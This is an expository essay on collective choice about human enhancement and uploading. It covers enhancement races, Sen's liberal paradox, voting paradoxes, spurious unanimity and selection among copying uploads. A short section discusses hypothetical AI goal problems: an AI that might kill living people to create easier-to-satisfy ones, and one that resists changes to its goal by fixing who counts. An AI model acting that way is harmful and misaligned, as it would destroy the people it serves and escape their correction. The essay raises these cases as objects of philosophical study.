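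The economist Amartya Sen proved that even a little personal freedom can conflict with what everyone prefers. In a later paper, *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, the philosopher Peter Singer takes Nozick's words to suggest that nobody is entitled to judge the outcome of free transactions. Singer finds it hard to show that the transactions harm the people involved, because the parents get the child they want and a child who grew from a purchased egg could not have existed otherwise. The problems appear when we consider society as a whole.

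One of these problems involves what economists call positional goods, whose value depends on rank. As Singer points out, a longer life is good for a child even if everyone else lives longer too, but extra height is an advantage only over shorter people. If parents could choose their children's height, they might start a "height race" that made each generation taller without benefiting anyone.

If height affected nothing but rank, one person's gain would be another's loss, and a town in which everyone grew equally would end up back at 0, minus the cost of the procedures. For the town to end up at −2, as in the first game, being taller must have other costs. Taller people need more food, larger houses and vehicles, and more fuel to travel. We can split the loss of 5 into 3 that cancels the advantage in rank and 2 that is wasted.

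Gyngell and Douglas think the height race may be less serious than people suppose. Tall people earn more and are more likely to have a long-term partner. But once researchers account for health and income, height itself is linked to greater well-being only in men, so parents of girls would have less reason to take part. Very tall people also have more heart problems and can find it harder to attract a partner. At some height, another inch would do a child more harm than good, even if it made him taller than more of his peers.

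They find two further problems in traits that have little to do with rank. One variant of the DARC gene protects against malaria but makes people more vulnerable to HIV. Where HIV is the more common threat, parents who want the best for their child will choose the other variant. If they all do, malaria epidemics could become so severe that hospitals and food supplies break down, and everyone could be worse off than if the population had kept a mixture of both variants. The other problem is that parents' choices could make people think more alike. There is evidence that groups whose members think differently solve hard problems better than groups who think alike. Most parents would probably choose genes that made their child cheerful and outgoing, but people prone to depression may have better analytical skills, and introverts may notice things that others miss.

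The malaria example differs from the first game, in which each person gains 2.95 by accepting, no matter how many others have accepted. If most children were vulnerable to malaria and it became more common, the next parents would do better to choose the variant that protects against it, and their choices would partly restore the mixture of variants. This correction would come too late for the children who already had the wrong variant, and it wouldn't work at all for a disease that nobody had foreseen. Parents who all took advice from the same AI might also make more uniform choices than parents who consulted different doctors.

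Gyngell and Douglas conclude that such problems could in principle justify regulating the genetic supermarket. They admit that we may never have strong enough evidence to show whether a particular problem will occur or how serious it will be.

### Enhancements that go out of date

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that people wouldn't necessarily avoid these races by choosing enhancements for their own sake. He imagines enhancements that improve as quickly as phones and computers. An enhancement would look clumsy within five years, and within ten it would be embarrassingly out of date and might not work at all.

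Many enhancements would be much harder to replace than an old phone. People can't go back and change the genes they had as embryos. An implant may have to go in during early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use it, as doctors recommend for cochlear implants in children born deaf. Surgery can leave scars that prevent a later operation. The newest version may also always be too expensive for most people to buy twice.

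Each group of young adults would therefore be outclassed by the next. Sparrow thinks people might be at their most competitive for only two or three years in their early twenties, compared with perhaps 20 to 30 years now. They would work furiously then and spend the rest of their lives falling behind. They might regret not having waited for a better enhancement, and envy the people who had. Some could even be worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant connected him to the internet, and who can no longer get batteries for it.

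Suppose an enhancement makes each year of a person's life 10 points better for 40 years. A better version comes out each year, and each one takes 1 point a year from everyone who lacks it, because they have to compete with the people who have it. The first enhanced person gains 400 points but loses 0 in the first year, 1 in the second and so on up to 39, a total of 780, so she ends up at −380. Refusing would have left her at −780, so she was right to accept, but if nobody had ever sold enhancements, she would have been at 0. If a better version came out only every ten years, she would lose just 60 points and end up at 340.

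Even if she wanted only a good memory and never cared about her rank, the younger people still get the jobs. Sparrow emphasizes this because earlier writers had traced the rat race to the pursuit of rank. The problem also depends heavily on how fast better versions come out. Sparrow accepts that there would be little to worry about if people had three or four decades before they fell behind. He also assumes that progress won't accelerate without limit. If AI took over the research, better versions might come out much faster than he imagines.

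People who could update their enhancements would escape the problem, and uploads might be the easiest to update because they are software. But for the woman of forty, a large update could be another transformative experience that changed her values again. To keep up, she might have to accept such a change every few years, and each one would put pressure on people who had not yet accepted it.

Sparrow thinks it can be rational both to accept an enhancement that can't be updated and to prefer that nobody had the choice. In the example, the woman would choose −380 over −780, but 0 over either. Hockey players once had similar preferences about helmets. Schelling, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report written after a player suffered a serious head injury. According to the report, players would not choose helmets individually, partly out of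 vanity and partly because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favor a rule that makes everyone wear one, a preference that can't be seen in their individual choices.

### When enhancement helps other people

Enhancement could also help other people. An enhanced scientist might cure a disease that her neighbors have, and someone whose genes protected her from an infection would be less likely to pass it on. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Sparrow discusses, points to "network effects", in which each person's enhancement becomes more useful as others are enhanced too. For example, a gift for a new kind of mathematics is more useful to someone who has people to discuss it with.

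If the spillover in the first game is positive, so that everyone gains 5 times the share who are enhanced instead of losing it, each person gains 3.05 by accepting, and everyone ends up at 8. If enhancement also leaves the user 3 worse off instead of 3 better off, each person loses 2.95 by accepting, so nobody accepts and everyone stays at 0, although each would have had 2 if everyone had accepted. A town in that position would have too little enhancement, and its people might want to pay one another to accept it.

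Most real enhancements would probably do both harm and good. If everyone in the original game also gains *b* times the share who are enhanced, universal enhancement leaves each person with 3 − 5 + *b*, which is better than 0 if *b* is more than 2. But each person would accept whether *b* was 0 or 4, because her own gain of 3 is much larger than the hundredth her choice adds to the effect on the town. So the clinic would be equally busy whether enhancement was making the town better or worse off. High demand would be evidence that people expected to gain by accepting, given what others were doing. Someone would have to measure the effects on other people to find out whether the town was better off.

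Sparrow accepts that network effects could outweigh the harm, but thinks obsolescence may weaken them. People with last year's enhancement might be unable to work with people who have this year's, just as old devices stop connecting to new ones. He also doubts that greater wealth would make up for falling behind, since average well-being in rich countries has not risen in step with incomes, though he acknowledges that economists dispute this evidence. He suggests judging each enhancement separately, which seems right, because resistance to an infectious disease and an advantage in job interviews have very different effects on other people.

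### Using AI without checking it

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses a prisoner's dilemma to model a choice that requires no new technology. People who use AI at work can check its answers when it matters, or they can accept nearly everything and get more done. For example, two colleagues might rely on each other's reports. If both check, each gets 3 points. If both delegate without checking, errors build up and each gets 2. If only one checks, that person works more slowly, still receives a report full of mistakes, and gets 1, while the other gets 4. Whatever one colleague does, the other does better by not checking, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

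Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in". Once most people delegate, careful users fall behind and feel pressure to do the same, much like the last person to accept enhancement in the second game. Hila writes the value of delegating when *n* people do it as:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit from each additional person who works the same way. Delegating is attractive at first because *C* is low. But beyond some number of users, *P* starts to fall because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

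The paper is a conceptual model without data, and it assumes the dilemma instead of deriving it. Its formula gives the value of delegating but not of checking, so it can't be used to determine whether people would keep delegating as quality fell. If the errors hurt mainly the person who failed to check, she would have her own reason to start checking again. The dilemma arises only if enough of the harm falls on others, as it does when colleagues build on one another's reports. Hila also considers lock-in only one possible outcome. A minority of users might keep checking because they care about understanding their work, and groups or institutions could set rules that made careless delegation less rewarding.

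Someone who has stopped checking her AI assistant's work can start again if she still knows how. If she has relied on it for so long that she can no longer recognize a mistake, she may first have to relearn the skill from a colleague who never stopped checking.

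## What it means for no one to have endorsed an outcome

In the town where universal enhancement left everyone at −2, all 100 people had signed consent forms, and all 100 would have preferred that nobody had signed. People who say that no one endorsed such a result can be making several different complaints, some much more serious than others.

People who say that no one endorsed an outcome may mean that it is Pareto-worse, as it was in that town. They may mean that a majority prefers a particular alternative. Or they may mean that people decided its parts separately and were never asked about the whole.

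A majority also rejects any outcome that is Pareto-worse than an alternative, because everyone prefers the alternative. But a majority can also reject an outcome that isn't Pareto-worse. If 60 people oppose a plan to upload the whole town and 40 want it, the plan isn't Pareto-worse than leaving things alone, because the 40 prefer it. The complaint that nobody considered the whole is about how the outcome came about, so it can apply even if people turn out to like the result.

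### Deciding one change at a time

Suppose three equal blocs of voters decide on three changes to humanity. They vote on each change separately, and each bloc votes according to the combination of changes it likes best.

| | End aging | Let people copy themselves | Edit desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

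Each change passes by two to one, so humanity gets all three, a combination that no one voted for. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gives a similar example, in which 13 voters decide three questions and the winning combination is the only one of the eight with no votes. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) proves that all the combinations sufficiently close to the winner can also have no votes.

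When people vote separately on four proposals, the most popular combination can lose on every one. Suppose three of 11 voters want to leave humanity as it is. The other eight each want three of the four changes, and a different two of them object to each change. Every change passes by 6 to 5, although more voters prefer "no change at all" than any other combination.

This has happened in real elections. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions, and found that nobody had voted for the combination that won in the county. But there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so more than 99 percent of the combinations were bound to get no votes. The result for three of those propositions, all on borrowing for the environment, is more informative. The winning combination, approving two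 and rejecting the other, was chosen by fewer than 6 percent of voters, while 26 percent voted for all three and 25 percent for none.

Humanity's future depends on far more than 28 decisions, so almost any future will be one that nobody voted for as a whole. We can't condemn a future for that alone. We also need to know whether the changes affect one another.

Brams and colleagues show that counting each question separately is equivalent to scoring every combination of answers, with each ballot adding a point for each answer that matches and subtracting a point for each that doesn't. In the example of the three blocs, making all three changes scores 3, each bloc's favorite scores 1 and making no changes scores −3. By this measure, making all three is a good compromise, because each bloc gets both changes it wanted and only one it didn't. That is reasonable if a bloc's dislike of the unwanted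 change doesn't depend on whether the other two are made.

But suppose each bloc thinks that people could remain recognizably human after any two of the changes but not after all three. It rates its favorite pair at 10, each of the other pairs at 5, no change at 0 and all three at −20. All three changes pass, and every bloc considers the result worse than no change. The ballots are the same as before, so no one could tell from the count whether the voters had reached a compromise or a disaster.

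The voters could avoid the disaster by voting on the changes one at a time and seeing each result before the next vote. Once any two had passed, all three blocs would reject the last. But whoever set the order would then decide which change humanity did without. Voting in sequence also works only if the voters still have the same values at the last vote, and they might not, because one of the changes edits desires.

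Another remedy is to vote on whole combinations of changes. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many combinations as they like, or rank them. That is manageable for three changes, which make eight combinations, but ten changes would make 1,024.

### When every option has a majority against it

A vote between whole outcomes can still fail to produce a winner. In 1846, the United States House of Representatives considered giving the president $2 million to negotiate for land from Mexico. It could approve the money, approve it with a ban on slavery in the new land (the Wilmot Proviso), or do nothing. Brams and colleagues use a political scientist's reconstruction of the members' preferences, and evenly split two groups whose preferences were uncertain. On their figures, each option would have lost to one of the others. The money with the ban would have beaten the money without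 it by 93 to 79, the money without the ban would have beaten doing nothing by 129.5 to 42.5, and doing nothing would have beaten the money with the ban by 107 to 65.

For each of the three options, a majority therefore preferred one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that this can happen, and it could just as easily happen in a choice between uploading, enhancement and staying as we are. A majority's rejection of an outcome is a strong objection to it only if there is some alternative that no majority would reject.

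### Ana, Ben and the right to decide for oneself

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that respecting people's private choices can lead to one outcome even when everyone prefers another. The Pareto test rejects such outcomes. It looks safer because they are hard to defend, but it can conflict with respecting private choices.

Suppose a clinic has room to upload one person. Ana distrusts uploading and would prefer that nobody do it, but she would rather go herself than have Ben go, because he has small children. Ben wants to upload, but he would rather Ana took the place, because she is ill.

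| Outcome | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uploads | 1st | 3rd | Ben prefers to upload, and it is his decision |
| Only Ana uploads | 2nd | 1st | Ana prefers not to, and it is her decision |
| Only Ben uploads | 3rd | 2nd | Both prefer that only Ana uploads |

If we respect each person's say over their own upload, only Ben uploads. Yet both would have preferred that only Ana did. If we also respect that shared preference, we have to reject all three outcomes.

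Sen's theorem is that no rule for making a society's choices can always select something while meeting three conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society doesn't choose the second when the first is available.
3. At least two people each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes.

The proof is short. Suppose Ana has the final say between *w* and *x*, and Ben between *y* and *z*. Ana ranks the four outcomes *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Ben ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Ana's say eliminates *x* and Ben's eliminates *z*. Both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, which eliminates *y* and *w*, so nothing is left. (If the two pairs share an outcome, as they do at the clinic, three outcomes are enough.)

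The conflict arises only because each person cares about what the other does. If Ana cared only about her own upload and Ben only about his, "only Ben" would suit them both. Sen's original example was a book that one person thought nobody should read, and we might well tell that person to mind their own business. It is harder to say this to Ana, because she may lose a friend if Ben uploads, and the town she lives in if enough people do.

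### Rights as permission to act

Nozick replied that rights aren't meant to rank outcomes. In a passage that the economist Mezzetti quotes, he argues that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Once Ana stays and Ben uploads, society has nothing left to decide. That removes the contradiction, but Ana and Ben both still have an outcome they like less than another they could have had.

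The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people give up their rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes his proposal as a system of alienable rights, designed to make liberty compatible with the Pareto principle. Ben could give up his claim to the place if Ana promised to take it. But once he did, Ana would rather break her promise, because she would most like neither of them to upload. Someone would have to make her keep it, and few people would want a court to order her to undergo an irreversible procedure because she had once agreed to it.

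Other theorists think Sen misdescribed rights. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) model them with a game form, which specifies what each person may do and what results from every combination of actions. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell their example of two people who each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's tastes. One wants the shirts to match and the other wants them to differ. Both play safe by choosing the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad, and both end up in white. The person who wanted to differ would rather be in blue. Since those two outcomes differ only in his own shirt, Sen's definition implies that society has violated his right, even though he chose the white shirt himself.

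We can treat Ana and Ben the same way by letting them act. If the clinic asks Ana first, she knows that Ben will take the place if she declines, so she takes it, and both prefer this outcome to "only Ben". If the clinic asks Ben first, he knows that Ana would decline, so he takes the place and the result is "only Ben". Both people are equally free to accept or refuse either way. An AI that arranged the appointments could therefore cause or avoid the Pareto-worse result by choosing whom to ask first, without limiting anyone's rights.

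Game forms don't remove the conflict altogether. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) notes that later researchers found several versions of it in games too. However, a survey by Yoshihara (2005) concludes that liberal values and the Pareto principle can generally be reconciled in this framework. Some game forms meet plausible liberal standards and have a stable outcome that is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The two findings are consistent, because some ways of assigning rights produce the conflict, but with enough care it may be possible to find one that doesn't.

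But someone has to decide what people may do. Sen made this point in reply to Gaertner and his co-authors, and Gotoh and colleagues use smoking to illustrate the difficulty. Hardly anyone disputes that people should choose their own shirts, but it is much less clear whether a smoker has a right to smoke in a shared room or the others have a right to clean air. Uploading looks like choosing a shirt if we consider only the person who does it, and more like smoking if it makes life harder for everyone else.

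Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that a list of permitted actions can capture rights that depend on motives. An employer may fire a worker, for example, but not because of her religion. A right to refuse enhancement would need a similar rule. Ana's employer could fire her for slow work but not for refusing enhancement. That rule would give her little protection once her enhanced colleagues made ordinary work look slow.

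According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events in different ways, and individual rights can still conflict with what everyone prefers. Ana and Ben may disagree because Ana calls uploading death and Ben calls it survival, but allowing for such differences doesn't solve the problem in general.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

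Suppose instead that everyone considers the whole outcome beforehand and wants it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that even then, their agreement may mean very little. He imagines people in a poor, traditional country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they think it will make life a little more convenient and change nothing else. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives an outside organization no reason to build the bridge.

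A plan to create millions of uploads could win support from two groups in the same way. The first hopes to live on as uploads, so it gains 10 if uploads are conscious and loses 20 if they aren't. The second wants tireless workers who can't suffer. It gains 10 if uploads aren't conscious and loses 20 if they are, because it would then have created millions of slaves.

| | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious | Its own probability of consciousness | Expected gain |
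|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that hopes to live on | 10 | −20 | 90% | 7 |
| Group that wants workers | −20 | 10 | 10% | 7 |

Each group expects to gain 7, so the plan passes unanimously. But whatever the truth is, one group will gain 10 and the other will lose 20. If the groups agreed on the probability of consciousness, *p*, the first would expect 30*p* − 20 and the second 10 − 30*p*. The first would expect to gain only if *p* were above two thirds, and the second only if it were below one third, so no single probability makes the plan good for both. The two expectations also add up to −10 whatever *p* is. Adding them assumes that the groups' utilities are on the same scale, but the case against the plan doesn't depend on that.

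The film that Maura and Noni both wanted to see had the same structure. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

People's agreement about the facts can also be misleading. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn was even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one, and so will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", a naive observer will believe them, but a more careful one can work out that both drew white and the number was even. The two people would realize this too if they heard each other's answers. An AI that asked millions of people about uploading in separate conversations could make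 the naive observer's mistake by counting their answers without asking what each person knew.

Some economists respect unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities. Mongin finds some unanimous preferences unpersuasive even then. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists want the second and dislike the first, and each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. I find this a much weaker reason to discount agreement than the upload example, because neither group is mistaken about the facts and both get a result they prefer to having no bridge. In the upload example, one group is certain to discover that it voted for something terrible.

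Mongin also separates whether an outcome is good from whether citizens have authorized it. He thinks spurious agreement probably creates a problem for democratic authority but doesn't overturn it. A government might therefore have to carry out the upload plan because people voted for it, even though their votes were poor evidence that it would benefit them.

### When the voters change

So far the voters have kept their values. Now suppose the town rejects a plan to upload everyone by 60 votes to 40. Over the next few years, 25 of the 60 opponents accept an enhancement that, as a side effect, makes them favor the plan. The town votes again and approves it by 65 to 35. Nobody has cheated, and a majority now wants the plan. It would have passed even if the enhancement had changed only 11 of the opponents.

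We can't simply hold people to the earlier vote. In 1959, Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by about the same margin. Hardly anyone thinks the first result should have stood. A rule that required a majority in both the earlier and the later vote, like Pettigrew's test for nudges, would stop the upload plan but would also have kept Swiss women from voting.

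Leaving out the 25 changed voters doesn't help either. The plan still wins 40 to 35 among the other 75, because all of the 25 had once opposed it. To restore the original result, we would have to count the 25 by their former values, despite their present objections.

It seems better to ask what changed their minds. A Swiss voter could hear arguments for women's suffrage, talk to his wife about it and still vote no. If the enhancement let the 25 understand the plan better, their new votes should carry some weight with the people who still oppose it. If it simply made the plan attractive to them, their votes show only that the enhancement worked. But the 25 would probably say in both cases that they now understood the plan better.

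### Copies and people who don't exist yet

Uploads might be able to change the result of a vote without changing anyone's mind. If a proposal were losing 40 to 60, one supporter could make 21 copies of herself and it would pass 61 to 60. The town could give all her copies one vote between them, which seems fair at first. After 20 years, though, they might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would have a good claim to her own vote. But if the town gave them separate votes then, it would still be rewarding people for making copies, after a delay.

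Future people raise a similar problem, because today's decisions affect how many there will be and what they will want. Dai (2010) discusses this in the blog post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Suppose an AI tries to do this by maximizing the total utility of everyone who ever exists. It might kill the people alive now and create others who are easier to satisfy, or persuade us to be content with the world as it is. If 100 people would rate their lives at 50, and the AI could replace them with 100 others who would rate theirs at 90, replacing them would raise the total unless the first group hated the idea enough to outweigh the gain.

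We could tell the AI to count only the people who are alive when it decides. Its goal would then change whenever someone was born or died, which is the inconsistency Dai's title refers to. By Omohundro's argument about goals, an AI that served the people alive today would try to keep its goal from changing, most simply by fixing the list of people permanently. Everyone born later would be left off the list, and the AI would eventually run the world for the benefit of people who had died.

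Dai also considers the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting the preferences of past people, future people and even people who could exist but never will. It is unclear how much weight each should get. If the AI weighted every possible set of preferences equally, they would give it no guidance, because for each possible person who would love a world of uploads, another would hate it just as much.

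### Combining selves and combining people

Pettigrew treated the woman of forty as a group of successive selves. Combining the preferences of different people raises many of the same problems, but it differs in important ways.

Pettigrew avoids spurious unanimity between selves by using only the woman's present beliefs. But no citizen can claim a similar right to decide for the others what is probably true. The two groups who voted for uploads would first have to agree on how likely uploads were to be conscious, and then they would disagree about the plan.

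A person's earlier and later selves also never exist at the same time. After the town's second vote, 35 people still oppose the plan and can remind the others of what they used to think. The woman's earlier self is gone once she is enhanced and can't object, so in that respect a town is better protected than a person. But if the woman gives her later self too much weight, she mostly harms her own life, whereas the 65 can upload 35 people who never wanted to be uploaded.

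### Whether an unendorsed outcome is bad

Someone could accept all of this and still ask why endorsement matters. Nobody approved the English language or modern science as a whole, and most of us are glad to have both. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He is writing about who owns what, and compares just steps to valid steps in a proof, which never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. On this view, we should judge a distribution by how it came about, not by whether it fits an overall pattern.

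If we extend Nozick's argument to enhancement, the town at −2 may well be just, since nobody in it stole, lied or used force. But it applies only to justice. A series of just steps can still take everyone from 0 to −2, so his argument can't show that the outcome is good.

Endorsement can't show that an outcome is good. The philosopher John Broome, in a passage quoted on the page *Pareto principle*, calls that principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what people prefer with what is good. He thinks we should connect people's preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or connect what is good for each person with what is good overall. If he is right, a future could be very good or terrible for the people in it, whether everyone endorsed it or no one did. A clinic that edited everyone's desires could get unanimous approval for either kind of future.

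This objection works best against the complaint that nobody voted on the overall outcome, since that is true of nearly every outcome. It is weaker when everyone understands both the outcome and the same alternative, and prefers the alternative for the same reasons. They could still be mistaken, but anyone who called the outcome good would have to explain what they had all missed.

The objection also relies on examples of things people can still change. English speakers drop words they no longer find useful, and scientists abandon theories. If the three blocs ended aging, filled the world with copies and edited their desires, they might be lucky and the result might be good. If it wasn't, they could vote again, but they might have no way to reverse the changes, and the editing might have left nobody who wanted to.

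## How competition can steer a population of altered minds

The supporter who made 21 copies of herself did it to win a vote. Copying can change a population just as much without a vote and without changing anyone's mind.

Suppose 99 out of 100 uploads spend part of each week with their families or in simulated gardens. The other works every waking hour and spends the extra income on copies of himself, who live the same way. If they keep multiplying faster than the rest, they will eventually make up most of the population. Biologists call this selection. It requires only that individuals differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some kinds multiply faster than others, so it can happen even if nobody wants the result.

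Suppose the number of workers grows 10 percent faster per period than the number of gardeners. There is one worker for every 99 gardeners at the start, and the ratio rises by a tenth each period:

workers ÷ gardeners after *t* periods = (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

The workers make up 99 percent of the population when the ratio reaches 99, which is 9,801 times its starting value. That takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 96.4 periods, so they pass 99 percent in the 97th period.

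| Periods | Workers' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 97 | 99% |

Most of the change comes between periods 25 and 75, so someone who checked after 25 periods would find a minority of one in ten and might not worry. A smaller advantage only delays the change. At 1 percent per period, the workers would need about 924 periods instead of 97. The length of a period also matters. If each period is a week, 97 periods take less than two years. If each is a human generation of 25 years, they take more than 2,400 years, and something else would probably have changed by then.

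In the enhancement games, each person accepted because she gained by accepting. Here, even if all 99 gardeners refused to change, gardeners would still end up as 1 percent of the population. A vote on whether constant work was a good way to live would then pass by 99 to 1.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways in which selection among uploads could eliminate everything we care about. He doesn't predict either. He wants to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it produced us. His first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", goes like this:

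1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
3. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread.
4. Uploads begin to rent abilities they used to have. They start with arithmetic, go on to language, and eventually pay a specialized module to make their personal decisions.
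5. Uploads who prefer to do things for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others displace them.

What remains could be a rich and complicated economy with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom compares its larger structures to corporations, which we value only for what they do for people, because we assume that corporations feel nothing. He worries that the machines replacing biological humans would not be conscious, but he doesn't object to the replacement itself.

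In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious. Humans enjoy jokes, love, sport and music partly because such tastes helped our ancestors reproduce. Among uploads, a taste for dancing might only take time away from work. If uploads without that taste can afford more copies of themselves, the population might end up doing nothing but repetitive labor, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

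Perhaps play would survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom is skeptical, because much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might also inspect minds directly, which would make display unnecessary, just as lenders look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

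### What the scenarios assume

| Assumption | Scenario that needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads can copy themselves freely | Both | Incomes can stay high enough to pay for inefficient pleasures |
| Resources are scarce | Both | Slower-growing kinds lose their share but need not disappear |
| Parts of different minds work well together | Mindless Outsourcers | Whole minds may remain the most efficient arrangement |
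| Consciousness costs more than it contributes | Mindless Outsourcers | Selection has no reason to remove it |
| Enjoyment gets in the way of work | All-Work-And-No-Fun | Cheerful workers multiply as fast as joyless ones |

The assumption about copying is easy to miss because we live in an unusual period. For about two centuries the world economy has grown faster than the population, so average incomes have risen. Bostrom attributes this to two limits on population growth: people want fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. Copying would remove the second limit immediately, since a copy is an adult from the start. Selection would then weaken the first, because uploads who wanted more copies of themselves would make more. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because even an expansion at the speed of light would add resources only as a power of the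 elapsed time, while unchecked copying is exponential.

Bostrom questions the assumption about parts. A module for mathematics might work well only with the language module it developed with, and both might need a particular decision-making module. Standard parts would then be useless, and something like a human mind might remain the best design. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, since our minds evolved under the constraints of neurons. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement doesn't apply here, because it covers silicon parts that do exactly what the old ones did, whereas the outsourcers would reorganize the mind.

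If resources aren't scarce, losing the competition need not mean that the gardeners run out of resources and die out. They might live on in the same numbers as a shrinking fraction of a growing population. Bostrom would call even this a disaster, because the resources that others used up could have supported more good lives. That is convincing if the others are unconscious, but if they are conscious and enjoy their lives, it is much less clear that anything terrible has happened.

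Error-checking alone might not keep the fast-growing kind from appearing. It could stop accidental changes when uploads copy themselves, but new kinds could also arise as people learn, enhance themselves or combine modules. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would surely copy themselves and give up leisure if it paid. The one worker among 100 is therefore a modest assumption. Bostrom's remedy is a single top-level authority that could change which ways of life are rewarded.

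### Hanson's competitive economy of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson also expects uploads to copy themselves until they are poor, but he is much more cheerful about it. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to make a copy if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can borrow money to buy its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100, and this one would be content with 20, while all the others want at least 50. She keeps making copies until the wage is close to 20. The others leave the profession, so one willing lawyer is enough to fill most of it with her copies.

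Hanson later told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would fall to roughly the cost of running its hardware, plus its share of training costs and whatever it takes to get two good candidates to compete for the job. An ordinary human couldn't live on that, but Hanson expects total wealth to rise enormously, so humans who owned part of it could live well. He also expects selection to favor uploads who value life even when it is hard or short, so most would be glad to exist.

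In his book *The Age of Em* (quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, 2016), Hanson adds that a poor upload need not be hungry, ill or in pain. Most jobs would be at least modestly interesting, because machines would do the dullest work. Poverty would also carry less shame when nearly everyone was poor.

Hanson rejects some of the assumptions behind Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. When a reader suggested removing self-awareness from uploads to make them easier to manage, he replied that no known part of the brain could be removed to do this while leaving the rest working. He also told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that uploads would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, and that most would descend from a few hundred very productive people. On this view, selection mainly determines who gets copied, and the remaining uploads are still recognizably human.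 But this may describe only an early stage. Hanson himself, in his 1994 article, expects values to evolve once copying is fast, and the mind may not stay hard to take apart.

Caplan thinks owners would threaten uploads with pain to make them work harder. Hanson replies in the book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers tried it, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they worked hard out of fear. Caplan's answer seems right, so Hanson's pleasant picture depends on uploads being able to leave their jobs.

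Caplan also doubts that humans would keep their investments. If uploads ran fast enough to go through about 100 generations in one human year, and each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, humans would have about a 40 percent chance of losing it within the year. He thinks the danger is small in practice, because owners would copy the most docile people they could find. But selecting for docility would do little to reassure someone who hoped that uploads would have good lives of their own. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), Caplan complains that Hanson says little about biological humans, although they would become people of leisure almost overnight.

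The contentment of Hanson's uploads may seem as suspicious as that of the man whose desire for company the clinic removed. But the clinic changed someone who had wanted something else, while the lawyer who is happy with 20 was always like that. Who exists has changed without anyone losing the values they had, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that change is a loss. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which Hanson himself declines to say that someone who studies such descendants and still disowns them is wrong.

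If the AI tells the woman of forty that an uploaded life is worth 90, that may be true at today's wages. But after a few years of copying, she would have to compete with people who needed much less than she did.

### When institutions no longer need people

Selection can also act on companies and governments, even without uploads. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence through ordinary AI progress, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

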